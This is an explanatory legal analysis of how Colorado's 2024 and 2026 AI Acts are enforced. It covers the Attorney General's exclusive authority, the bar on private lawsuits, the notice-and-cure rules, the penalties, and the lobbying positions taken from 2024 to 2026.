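# Colorado's AI Act: enforcement by the Attorney General alone and the push for private suits

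## What the law says about who may enforce it

Colorado's AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (the 2024 Act), became law on May 17, 2024. It was the first comprehensive state law in the United States on the development and use of artificial intelligence, and it dealt with AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Only the state Attorney General could enforce it. Consumer, labor and civil rights groups asked for a private right of action, which would let people harmed by a violation sue the violator under the same law. Business groups opposed one. The Colorado General Assembly delayed the 2024 Act and, before its duties took effect, replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (the 2026 Act). The 2026 Act became law on May 14, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

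The 2024 Act placed duties on developers, the companies that make AI systems, and on deployers, the companies that use them to make consequential decisions. These are decisions that materially affect a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, something important, such as a job, a home, a loan or insurance. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on training data, known limitations and bias testing. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess the impact of each system at least once a year, and tell people before a decision that AI would play a part in it. After an adverse decision, they had to give the person a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and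 an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Some deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program and the assessments but still had to give the notices.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the 2026 Act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management program. It keeps a notice before the decision, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a right to correct inaccurate data and a right to human review. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new in 2026, but the appeal in the 2024 Act already included it. The condition on human review has changed from "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must now have training and the authority to override the decision. The remaining requirements for the Attorney General to enforce are mostly procedural. A missing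 notice is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care, though the harm it causes is often harder to value in money.

### Ordinary enforcement of the Consumer Protection Act

Both AI laws are part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a 1969 law against deceptive business conduct. Under both, a violation is a deceptive trade practice, the Consumer Protection Act's term for conduct it penalizes. For most deceptive trade practices, the Attorney General, a district attorney (a local public prosecutor) or an injured private person can sue.

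Section 6-1-103, reproduced in FindLaw's *Attorney general and district attorneys concurrently responsible for enforcement*, gives the attorney general and district attorneys shared power to sue. Neither has to prove that the practice had a significant impact on the public, a requirement the legislature removed for them in 2019. They also don't have to show that anyone lost money, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *The Colorado Consumer Protection Act*, a chapter of the state's model civil jury instructions. They can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties.

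Section 6-1-112 sets the penalties. The text at CounselStack, which includes amendments that took effect in August 2025, allows up to $20,000 for each violation and counts each consumer or transaction as a separate violation. The maximum rises to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Violating a court order issued under the Consumer Protection Act carries a penalty of up to $10,000. With a few exceptions, the money goes to the state's general fund rather than to the people affected.

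Private suits come under section 6-1-113. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113*, current through fall 2025, opens the courts to an injured person who is an actual or potential consumer of the defendant's goods, services or property, and to a person injured in the course of business. A successful plaintiff recovers the largest of these amounts:

- actual damages, with interest;
- $500;
- three times actual damages, if clear and convincing evidence shows bad faith, meaning fraudulent, willful, knowing or intentional conduct that caused injury.

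The defendant also pays the plaintiff's costs and reasonable attorney fees. When the loss is small, the fees can matter more than the damages, because few lawyers could afford to take the case without them. A plaintiff who sues frivolously and in bad faith, or to harass, pays the defendant's fees instead.

The jury instructions treat the $500 as a minimum for plaintiffs who have already proved actual damages, not as a fixed award for any violation. A private plaintiff must also prove that the practice significantly affected the public, which public enforcers no longer have to prove, and that it caused the plaintiff's own loss. The Colorado Supreme Court has added a requirement of intent, so negligence or an honest mistake is a complete defense to a claim of misrepresentation. A winning class may obtain actual damages, an injunction and attorney fees, but not the $500 minimum or triple damages.

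Section 6-1-113 allows private suits over any deceptive trade practice on the Consumer Protection Act's list. If the legislature adds violations of an AI law to that list, the section allows private suits over them too, unless another clause bars them. Both AI Acts add violations to the list, and both contain such a clause.

### Section 6-1-1706 of the 2024 Act

Subsection (1) of the 2024 Act's enforcement section, which FindLaw reproduces as codified, gave the Attorney General exclusive authority to enforce the law "notwithstanding section 6-1-103". That phrase excluded district attorneys, who would otherwise have shared the power. Subsection (2) made a violation an unfair trade practice, and a separate amendment added it to the list of deceptive trade practices. These provisions let the Attorney General use the Consumer Protection Act's existing penalties and injunctions.

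Subsection (3) created an affirmative defense: facts that defeat a case even if a violation occurred, and that the defendant must prove. A common misreading treats it as a safe harbor for any company that followed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Following a framework was only half of the defense. The company also had to discover the violation and cure it, and the discovery and cure had to result from one of three things:

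- feedback that the company encouraged deployers or users to give;
- adversarial testing or red teaming, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail;
- an internal review process.

To use the defense, a company had to find and fix its own violation and also follow a recognized framework. A company that first learned of its violation from the Attorney General's investigators therefore had no defense, even if its NIST program was exemplary. The company had to comply with both the NIST framework and the ISO standard, unless it used another recognized framework at least as strict as the 2024 Act or one that the Attorney General had designated. Under subsection (4), the company bore the burden of proving that it met all these requirements.

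The frameworks were also a benchmark for judging whether a deployer's risk management program was reasonable, which may explain the confusion. A deployer that met all its duties under the Act and the Attorney General's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the Attorney General could rebut that presumption with evidence. The presumption applied only to the duty of care, so it did not protect a deployer accused of failing to send a notice.

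Subsection (5) preserved all rights, claims and remedies available under other laws. It also limited the affirmative defense and the presumption of reasonable care to cases brought by the Attorney General, so a company facing a private discrimination suit under an older statute could not use either one. Subsection (6) barred private suits based on the 2024 Act. The Act did not provide the basis for, and was not subject to, a private right of action for violations of the Act itself "or any other law".

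Subsection (5) preserves other claims, which makes it very hard to read the words "or any other law" as giving a company immunity from every kind of private suit because it used AI. Taken alone, the words could suggest that, but this reading would leave subsection (5) almost nothing to preserve. The two provisions fit together if a person could sue over a decision involving AI when some other law made the company's conduct unlawful, but could not base the suit on a breach of the 2024 Act, either directly or through section 6-1-113. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, likewise contrasts the general right to sue under section 6-1-113 with the bar in subsection (6). Colorado never implemented the 2024 Act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so no court had occasion to settle the wording in an enforcement case.

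### Section 6-1-1706 of the 2026 Act

The legislature rewrote the section in 2026 but kept its number. Only the Attorney General may now enforce the duties of developers and deployers, regardless of anything else in the same title of the Colorado statutes, and any part of the Consumer Protection Act that conflicts with this exclusive authority does not apply. These clauses prevent district attorneys from enforcing the duties and bar private suits under section 6-1-113. Subsection (4) adds that the 2026 Act creates no "new private right of action", and section 6-1-1709 repeats this.

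Subsection (4) also preserves existing rights and remedies, including those under the state's anti-discrimination statute, product liability law and the Consumer Protection Act itself. The reference to the Consumer Protection Act probably means that a person can still sue over a deceptive practice the Act already listed, such as a knowingly false statement about what a product does, but not over a missing AI notice. The subsection omits the phrase "or any other law", which caused most of the difficulty in the 2024 wording. Discrimination suits under older law continue, and a separate section covers how developers and deployers divide the fault.

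The main addition is notice and cure, a requirement to warn a company and give it time to fix a violation before suing. If the Attorney General considers a cure possible, the office must send a notice of violation and may sue only if the company fails to cure the violation within 60 days of receiving the notice. The Attorney General need not offer this period to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. If a violation comes to light during an existing case, a court may count a cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty.

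The 2026 Act does not define "cure", "knowingly" or "repeatedly", and the breadth of the exceptions depends on those words. The Colorado Department of Law, the Attorney General's office, filed draft rules on August 11, 2026 and issued an interim draft on October 6. In a cover letter to the interim draft, the office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. Crenshaw asked the office to write the policy into the rules and to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. Crenshaw is right that the statement is not binding, so neither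 companies nor applicants can rely on the letter.

Starting in January 2028, the Attorney General must report to the legislature on enforcement each year. The report must count the cases filed and completed, the cure periods offered, the cure periods that companies failed to meet, and the violations for which no cure was possible, with separate figures for developers and deployers. It does not have to include the number of complaints from the public, so legislators cannot calculate from the required figures what share of complaints led to action.

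These provisions on notice, cure and reporting are all in subsection (3), which expires on January 1, 2030. The reporting duty therefore ends along with the cure period, though summaries tend to mention only the cure period. Only two reports will be mandatory, in January 2028 and January 2029. From 2030, the Attorney General will be free to sue without warning, and the legislature will no longer be guaranteed a count of how often that happens.

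The 2026 Act does not include the 2024 Act's affirmative defense, so following the NIST framework or the ISO standard gives a company no defense under the statute. Good internal controls may help it catch a violation early or cure one within 60 days. Under the 2024 Act, a company could escape liability only by finding its own violation. It can now wait for the Attorney General's letter and still avoid a suit, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

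### A landlord and 200 applicants

Suppose a Colorado landlord uses a screening score to reject 200 apartment applicants without giving any of them notice of it, and the score mattered enough in each rejection for either Act to apply. At one violation per applicant, the maximum public penalty under either Act is 200 × $20,000, or $4 million, because both use the penalties in section 6-1-112. If ten of the applicants were elderly, the maximum would be 190 × $20,000 plus 10 × $50,000, or $4.3 million. The Attorney General might also argue that the landlord missed two notices for each person, one before the decision and one after it, which would double the total. No court has ruled on that way of counting.

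Under the 2024 Act, the Attorney General could have sued at once. The landlord could have avoided liability only by proving that it had already found and cured the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework. Under the 2026 Act, the same landlord will probably receive a letter first. If it sends the missing notices and the Attorney General accepts them as a cure, the penalty falls from a possible $4 million to nothing. It is not clear that the landlord is entitled to that letter, because 200 identical omissions could be one uncorrected error or a violation repeated 200 times.

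A rental applicant who is rejected after being scored by an AI system cannot sue to enforce either the 2024 Act or the 2026 Act. The 2024 Act would have let the applicant ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The 2026 Act lets the applicant ask for an explanation, correction and human review, but the applicant must first learn of the score. If the landlord ignores the request, the applicant can report it to the Attorney General. The applicant may still be able to sue under other law, for example if the score discriminated by race, but a missing notice alone gives no right to sue.

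Without the bar on private suits, the applicant could have tried to sue under section 6-1-113. Suppose the applicant paid a $50 application fee and would have gone elsewhere after seeing a notice about the score. If a court accepted the $50 as damage caused by the missing notice, it would award the $500 minimum, which exceeds even three times the fee. For a proven loss of $1,000, the court would award $1,000, or $3,000 if the landlord acted in bad faith. In each case, the landlord would also pay the applicant's attorney's fees.

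The applicant would still have to show a significant public impact. Evidence of 200 rejections would help but would not be conclusive, since a Colorado appeals court once found 223 other affected consumers too few because they made up only 1 percent of the product's buyers. An applicant who would have applied anyway would also struggle to show that the missing notice caused any loss. If all 200 applicants joined a class action over the $50 fee, they would recover a total of $10,000 plus attorney fees, compared with $100,000 if each sued alone and won the $500 minimum.

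A rejected job applicant would have more difficulty suing than a rejected tenant. Both AI laws protect job applicants, but section 6-1-113 allows suits by consumers of the defendant's goods, services or property and by people injured in the course of their business or occupation. A job applicant is not clearly in either group. Deleting the bar on private suits might therefore have helped tenants and borrowers more than workers, unless the legislature also gave workers an explicit right to sue.

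## The case for private suits and the case for the Attorney General alone

The dispute over private suits began before the 2024 Act became law. On April 24, 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital civil rights nonprofit, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was then considering the bill, to let consumers and workers sue. BSA (2024), a trade association for the business software industry, wrote the same day to praise the bill for ruling out private suits.

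A legislative task force later considered changes to the new law. At its December 20, 2024 hearing, technology groups asked for easier compliance and several privacy advocates asked for a private right of action, Privacy Daily reported in *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). Many business groups objected mainly to the law's duties and took no position on who should enforce them.

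### What the consumer, labor and civil rights groups asked for

In December 2024, thirteen groups sent a joint letter asking legislators and the task force to let both consumers and local district attorneys take companies that broke the law to court. The groups also wanted to keep much of the 2024 Act, including the Attorney General's power to write rules. Six signers were from Colorado, including the ACLU of Colorado, the union federation Colorado AFL-CIO and Towards Justice, a legal nonprofit for workers. The seven national signers included Consumer Reports, CDT, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, which published a copy of the letter.

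The groups' slides for the task force, titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, turned this request into four changes to the statute:

- delete the word "exclusive" from the clause on the Attorney General's authority;
- make violations enforceable through the Consumer Protection Act's general provisions on deceptive trade practices;
- delete the clause that barred private suits;
- limit the affirmative defense, which the groups called a right to cure, to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

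The first change would have restored district attorneys' power to enforce the Act, and the next two would have let private plaintiffs sue under section 6-1-113. The last would have denied the defense to the landlord who rejected 200 applicants without notice.

The proposed wording left a gap for workers, because section 6-1-113 does not clearly cover rejected job applicants. The 2024 Act defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, but that definition applied only within the Act. Three of the six Colorado signers were labor organizations, and CDT's request in April 2024 had named workers.

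By July 2025 the request was softer. Consumer Reports' one-page brief *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* listed what consumer, worker, housing and civil rights groups wanted from legislators. On enforcement, they wanted either a private right of action or "enforcement resources" for the Attorney General. The second option would have given the office more resources without widening its legal powers or adding another enforcer. Consumer Reports gave no budget or number of staff, and the earlier request to let district attorneys enforce the law was gone.

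These remedies address different problems. More money for the Attorney General would ease a staff shortage, but one office would still choose the cases, and a harmed person would still have no claim under the AI law. Letting district attorneys enforce the law would add staff and end the dependence on one office, but it wouldn't give the harmed person a claim either. A private right of action would provide one, though only for people who could find a lawyer and prove a loss.

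In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), its May 14 statement on the 2026 Act, EPIC wrote that individual Coloradans have no right to hold companies accountable in court for violating their rights. It also listed the duties that the legislature had removed, but did not return to the arguments about staffing or deterrence.

### Limited staff and hidden systems

CDT argued that relying on the Attorney General and district attorneys would lead to inadequate enforcement because they were understaffed and had many other demands on their time. At that point, the bill still let district attorneys share in enforcement. The legislature removed them before passage, leaving only the Attorney General, so the objection applies more strongly to the enacted law.

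The coalition's slides gave state privacy laws across the country and New York City's law on automated hiring tools as examples of weak enforcement. For the New York law, CDT cited a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, which found that few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures the law required. The New York example is weaker support for private suits because the coalition blamed the failure mainly on the law's narrow scope, which let employers decide whether the law covered their tools, and mentioned weak enforcement as a contributing cause.

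Hidden systems also make private suits difficult. The coalition pointed out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company uses an automated system unless the company discloses it. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, because such decisions are unpopular and disclosure attracts regulators and may reveal that a tool doesn't work. An applicant who never learns of a score cannot sue over it. The Attorney General has the same difficulty but can demand documents before filing a case. Private suits would add most when people already know about a system, either from some notice by the company or from a worker who spoke out, and there are more cases than one office can pursue.

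Business groups proposed a different way to deal with the Attorney General's limited staff. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, the technology executives' network TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested a complaints procedure. A company that made an adverse decision about someone would tell that person they could report concerns to the Attorney General. The office would look for patterns in these reports across companies, industries and systems, and use them to choose its investigations.

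A small office could use the information in complaints. But a complaint would have replaced the person's right to appeal the decision, and the office would not have had to act on the complaint. The same proposals would have reduced the office's other sources of information by ending companies' duty to report discrimination they discovered themselves and letting the Attorney General demand documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

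### Compensation and existing law

CDT wanted people to be able to seek remedies themselves instead of waiting for an agency. The ACLU of Colorado (2025) made a similar argument about the Colorado Privacy Act, calling the lack of an express private right of action a "critical shortcoming" that limits people's ability to seek redress. Adding public enforcers would not meet this objection, since district attorneys already share enforcement of the Privacy Act with the Attorney General, and a penalty paid to the state does not compensate an applicant who lost an apartment.

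Several business groups replied that other laws already protect people. In an April 2024 memo to legislators, TechNet listed federal bodies that could already act against unlawful uses of AI, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice, and argued that any new law should fill gaps. The technology industry association Chamber of Progress told the task force that Colorado's civil rights law already covers algorithms and that legislators should close any loopholes sector by sector. Its letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), is dated December 2025 but apparently went out a year earlier. In August 2025 the industry groups NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association joined several think tanks in making the same point about current law in TechFreedom's letter *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law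 (SB 24-205)* (2025). In these three documents, none of the groups took a position on who should enforce the AI law.

The reply is strongest for discrimination, because both Acts left existing discrimination claims intact. It is weaker when a company refuses someone an explanation or a chance to correct a false record, since older law may offer no claim for that. CDT also argued that people cannot use their existing rights if they don't know how a company evaluated them. If that is correct, a missing notice can keep an applicant from discovering grounds for a discrimination suit.

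### Deterrence

CDT asked for penalties large enough that a company would lose more by ignoring the notice requirement than it would gain by hiding a discriminatory system. It also wanted the maximum fine for skipping an impact assessment to exceed the expected cost of doing one.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of a penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain from breaking the law. Suppose the landlord with 200 rejected applicants gains $50,000 by staying silent. A 1.25 percent chance of paying the maximum public penalty of $4 million cancels that gain. If a court would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to reach 12.5 percent.

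Private suits would mainly raise the chance that a business has to pay something. For the landlord, 200 separate suits at the $500 minimum would cost far less than the maximum public penalty, but they could still matter more than that penalty if the Attorney General was unlikely to bring a case. They would do little if most applicants could not prove a loss or never found out about the score.

A right to cure weakens deterrence further, because a company can wait for the warning letter before it complies. The business groups answered that many violations would be honest mistakes, and that a warning is enough for those.

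### Consistent enforcement and one official's priorities

BSA said only that exclusive enforcement helps ensure a consistent approach. It gave no example, but if private plaintiffs and district attorneys across the state could all sue, trial courts might interpret the same duty differently until a higher court settled the matter. A company would have to prepare for the strictest interpretation. With one enforcer, it can follow one office's guidance. BSA later gave the task force a markup of the Colorado General Assembly's text, in December 2024, that rewrote many of the duties but kept exclusive enforcement and the bar on private suits.

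The drawback is that enforcement then depends on one official's priorities. The coalition did not develop this point at length, though deleting the word "exclusive" would have addressed it. In a May 2023 speech, *The Way Forward on Data Privacy*, when Colorado's privacy law was new, Attorney General Phil Weiser said his office would focus on willful noncompliance and help companies that tried to comply but made mistakes (Weiser, 2023). That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means that a person harmed by an honest mistake may see no case. A later Attorney General could also choose differently, so having a single enforcer may not keep the treatment of companies consistent over time.

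Rules are another way to get consistency. The coalition wanted the Attorney General to keep the power to interpret the law through rules, which could guide courts no matter who brought the case. BSA preferred clear requirements in the statute to a broad rulemaking, and the three business groups wanted to stop the Attorney General from adding requirements by rule. Private suits would threaten consistency less if the statute or the rules defined the main terms first.

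Some people doubted that the Attorney General was the right person to interpret the law. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Colorado startup Thumper AI, told the Senate committee that a commission of AI experts should do most of the regulating, because companies and prosecutors might read the bill's vague language very differently. CDT wanted the Colorado Civil Rights Division, the state agency that handles discrimination complaints, to have at least some authority over claims of algorithmic discrimination.

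### Vague duties

Douglas Johnson, writing for the Consumer Technology Association in April 2024, called the duty of reasonable care vague and ambiguous because AI changes so quickly that a precaution reasonable now may not be reasonable later. Johnson did not discuss private suits. Speaking for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, Modugno (2024), in *SB24-205 Opposition Testimony*, warned that the bill's definitions, disclosure duties and "potentially, uneven enforcement" would discourage innovation. The bill already barred private suits, so the warning concerned public enforcement.

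The vagueness of the duties is nevertheless a serious argument against private suits. A broad law is easier to live with if the enforcer can ignore trivial cases. An unsigned commentary submitted to the Senate committee complained that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include a toaster. Its author accepted that public prosecutors were unlikely to pursue toaster makers, but thought the wording would still frighten investors. Under a private right of action, companies could not rely on prosecutors' restraint, because any injured person with a lawyer could sue over a borderline case.

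The coalition also objected to the reasonable care standard. It wanted a plain ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, because ordinary discrimination law does not excuse a company for having been careful. It also defended broad definitions, arguing that companies would use narrow ones to exempt themselves without telling anyone. The three business groups proposed defining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. The two sides disagreed about how strict the law should be, but either change would have given courts a more familiar standard.

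This objection was mainly about the duty of care, which the 2026 Act dropped, but companies can still dispute which systems the law covers.

### Paperwork errors and the right to cure

The concern about suits over paperwork matters more when a law's duties are mostly procedural. The three business groups raised it in 2024 as a reason for notice and cure. They wanted to encourage compliance rather than punish companies that acted in good faith but missed a technical requirement of a new law. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), the slides that accompanied their proposals, lists an opportunity to cure among the five main requests.

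Under the groups' 2024 proposal, the Attorney General would have had to tell the company what the violation was and how to fix it, and could have sued only if the company failed to act within 90 days. The groups said this would restore a chance to cure that earlier versions of the bill had included, but they asked for considerably more. The introduced bill provided for notices only in the first year, and only if the enforcer thought a chance to cure was warranted. The groups' proposal had no end date and no exception for deliberate violations.

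Notice and cure fits with exclusive enforcement because a 90-day wait that binds only the Attorney General gives a company little protection if private plaintiffs can sue on the first day. The two requests were not always made together. BSA's markup, for example, kept the Attorney General as sole enforcer without adding a cure period.

CDT objected that even the introduced bill's right to cure seemed to cover willful violations. CDT would have allowed a cure only for clearly defined, inadvertent violations, and the coalition's limit of 100 consumers took the same approach. A cure also helps future applicants more than past ones. Sending the landlord's missing notices would bring the company into compliance, but the apartment may already have been rented to someone else.

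Fear of private suits over harmless errors is most justified when a law awards a fixed sum for every violation. But under the coalition's amendment, plaintiffs would have had to prove a loss and a significant public impact, as section 6-1-113 requires. A company might still settle a weak claim because defending against it would cost more.

In the *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025), Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, also objected to changes that would have created a "liability system" with higher legal risks for all businesses. Furman did not name private suits as the source of those risks, so the Chamber's view of such suits is unclear from the statement.

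### Costs to small firms

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) gave the year's most direct endorsement of the Attorney General's role in its August 20 comments on a draft replacement for the 2024 Act. It welcomed the draft's choice of the Attorney General as enforcer and its lack of a new private right of action. It also warned that small businesses would face unsustainable compliance costs and still not know whether they could face enforcement. Modugno had already argued in 2024 that small start-ups lacked the money to comply.

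Most of these costs do not depend on who enforces the law. A small company has to prepare notices and answer requests whether the Attorney General or a customer can sue. Private suits would add the cost of insurance, settlements and legal defense, which would be harder for a firm with ten employees to absorb than for one with ten thousand. None of the business documents includes an estimate of this added cost.

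Consumer Reports' July 2025 brief supports the business side on one point. It listed exclusive enforcement by the Attorney General among the features that minimized burdens on Colorado businesses, along with the exemptions for firms with fewer than fifty employees. In its slides, the coalition had called that threshold far higher than those in other civil rights, labor and consumer laws. A small firm's software can still reject many applicants, and the coalition also argued that a small firm should lose the exemption if it used AI to make decisions about a large number of people.

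### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much legal risk a business should bear so that a harmed person can be paid. Much of it depends on facts:

- How many violations can the Attorney General's office investigate and take to court, and how far would more money raise that number?
- How often would people learn enough about a hidden system to bring a case of their own?
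- How many people harmed by an AI decision already have a usable claim under discrimination law or another older law?
- Would private plaintiffs sue mostly over real losses or over technical errors, given what the Consumer Protection Act makes them prove?
- Would several enforcers produce conflicting readings that rules and appeals courts could not soon resolve?
- How much would private suits add to what small firms already spend on compliance?

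## How enforcement was bargained over from 2024 to 2026

On enforcement, advocates mainly asked for a private right of action, and they never came close to getting it. The 2024 bill ruled out private suits from the day it was introduced, and a failed 2025 amendment and the 2026 Act ruled them out too. The texts differed in how much chance they gave a company to fix a violation before the Attorney General sued.

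### The 2024 bill

Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the 2024 bill. As introduced, it gave "exclusive authority" to enforce it to the Attorney General and the district attorneys together, so local prosecutors could have brought cases. The introduced bill also barred private suits, in a provision that already included the words "or any other law", so the bar was not a late concession to business groups.

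Under the bill as introduced, an enforcer who thought a cure was warranted had to send the company a notice and wait 60 days before suing. This requirement applied from July 2025 through June 2026. After that, the enforcer could decide case by case whether to offer a cure. The bill listed factors to consider, including the number of violations, the company's size, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether human or technical error had probably caused the violation.

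By the time the bill passed, legislators had removed district attorneys' enforcement power and the cure provisions, so companies would face a single enforcer but get no warning period. The affirmative defense also became easier to use in most respects. In the introduced bill, it required a company to cure a violation within 60 days of discovering it and send the enforcer evidence that it had mitigated any harm. The final text dropped both requirements and extended the defense to violations found through internal review, not just through feedback or adversarial testing. Only the part on frameworks became stricter, since following the NIST framework alone was no longer enough.

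Governor Jared Polis signed the bill reluctantly and asked for revisions, according to The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). The law's duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026, which left legislators one full regular session, in 2025, to revise the law.

### The task force

The legislature's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone was vice chair. Its 26 members included people from the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado, CDT and Consumer Reports, and from the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Advocates asked for private suits at the December 20 hearing, and the two who spoke for consumer groups, Matt Scherer of CDT and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, were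 themselves members of the task force.

That month, Attorney General Phil Weiser told Privacy Daily that his office would write rules after legislators had made any changes to the law in 2025. Companies would have to wait until then for his office's interpretation of the law.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, sorted the proposed changes into four categories according to how close the two sides were:

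- **Apparent consensus.** The report described these changes as minor and gave no examples.
- **Consensus achievable with more time.** The examples included the definition of a consequential decision and the timing of impact assessments, but nothing on who enforces the law.
- **Consensus dependent on other changes.** The definition of algorithmic discrimination was one example. Agreement on it depended partly on what companies had to do to prevent discrimination and "how those obligations are enforced".
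- **Firm disagreement.** The examples included whether to offer any chance to cure before the Attorney General acted, and how far the Attorney General's power to make rules should extend.

The report does not name a private right of action in any category, nor does it mention restoring the district attorneys' power. The lists were only examples, so the omission does not show that the task force rejected private suits, and the phrase about how obligations "are enforced" may have been meant to include them. However, the report was supposed to frame the next round of talks, and it named notice and cure as a topic but not private suits.

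Positions on the Attorney General's role hardened as the Colorado AI Impact Task Force finished its work. The task force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), a draft dated January 30, listed the scope of rulemaking among the issues on which consensus looked achievable. The final report listed it among the issues on which there was firm disagreement. The newsletter Byte Back, which covered the last meeting on January 31, included the Attorney General's role in enforcing transparency among the points in dispute.

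### The failed amendment of 2025

On April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, Rodriguez and Titone introduced a bill to amend the 2024 Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). It kept the Attorney General as the only enforcer, with power to investigate violations and enforce the law from January 1, 2027. Most duties would have started on the same day, but deployers would have owed consumers some disclosures from May 1, 2026, according to Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025), a nonpartisan estimate of the bill's costs. Nobody could have enforced that duty for the first eight months, and the bill did not specify whether the Attorney General could later bring a case over violations from those months.

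The bill contained no notice and cure period, which business groups had requested, and it made the affirmative defense much harder to use. A company would have had to:

- discover the violation through adversarial testing or internal review, since feedback from users would no longer count;
- cure it within seven days of discovering it;
- have complied with the rest of the law, and with a recognized framework, at all relevant times;
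- show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from its own negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers.

The last condition resembles the consumer and labor coalition's proposal of December 2024, but its limit is ten times as high. Under the 2025 bill, the landlord with 200 rejected applicants could still have used the defense if it discovered on its own that the notices were missing, sent them within a week and proved it had not been negligent.

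The bill kept the existing bar on private suits and added a second clause on them to the section on deployers' duties. Under the new clause, the section created no private right of action, gave consumers no new rights under any other law and took away none of their existing rights. Legislative Council Staff wrote that "clarifying" this point might slightly reduce the trial courts' work.

The fiscal note does not explain what was unclear. One likely source of confusion is the phrase "or any other law" in the old bar, which made it hard to tell what happened to suits under older statutes. Another possible source is the bill's longer impact assessments, which would have required deployers to assess the risk of violating labor law and the Colorado Privacy Act. Deployers may have feared that plaintiffs would base new claims on those assessments. The remark is poor evidence that the 2024 Act allowed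 private suits. The same note predicted less work for district attorneys on deceptive trade practices, although the 2024 Act had already excluded them from enforcing it.

The bill lasted a week. At the hearing on May 5, witnesses for the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. The Colorado Sun reported objections to the start date, the cost of compliance and the treatment of anti-fraud systems, but none to the choice of enforcer. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, complained that industry had received 90 percent of what it wanted and still could not agree on how the law should regulate it.

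Rodriguez had planned to offer a delay of about two months, to April 2026. After hearing the technology association's opposition, he asked the committee to postpone the bill indefinitely, which in Colorado kills it, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2. Later that day Weiser, the only official with power to enforce the 2024 Act, joined Polis and four other Democratic officeholders in a letter asking legislators to delay it until January 2027.

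### The special session

The legislature tried again in a special session in August 2025. According to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, several competing bills died before legislators agreed on a last-minute amendment to delay the 2024 Act to June 30, 2026. Not every draft would have changed who enforced the Act. For example, the replacement text that the Consumer Technology Association commented on that month kept the Attorney General as enforcer and created no new private right of action.

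The delay pushed the Attorney General's first possible case back by five months and gave both sides part of another regular session to negotiate.

### The work group's proposal

Polis set up a new work group in October 2025. Its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (AI Policy Working Group, 2026), came out in March. The draft made the Attorney General the only enforcer and provided in two places that it created no new private right of action. It also preserved existing rights under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law.

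The main gain for business was a right to notice and cure, which would give a company 90 days to fix a violation and would have no end date. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber had asked for the same two terms in 2024, but the work group added an exception that would let the Attorney General skip the cure period if a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

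The draft also specified how developers and deployers would share liability for discrimination. This matters to private enforcement because discrimination suits under older law are one of the main ways a person harmed by an AI decision can still sue. In such a suit, the court divides fault between the two companies according to their relative responsibility. If a rejected tenant wins $10,000 in damages, and the court finds the landlord 70 percent at fault and the developer of the screening tool 30 percent, the landlord's share is $7,000 and the developer's is $3,000.

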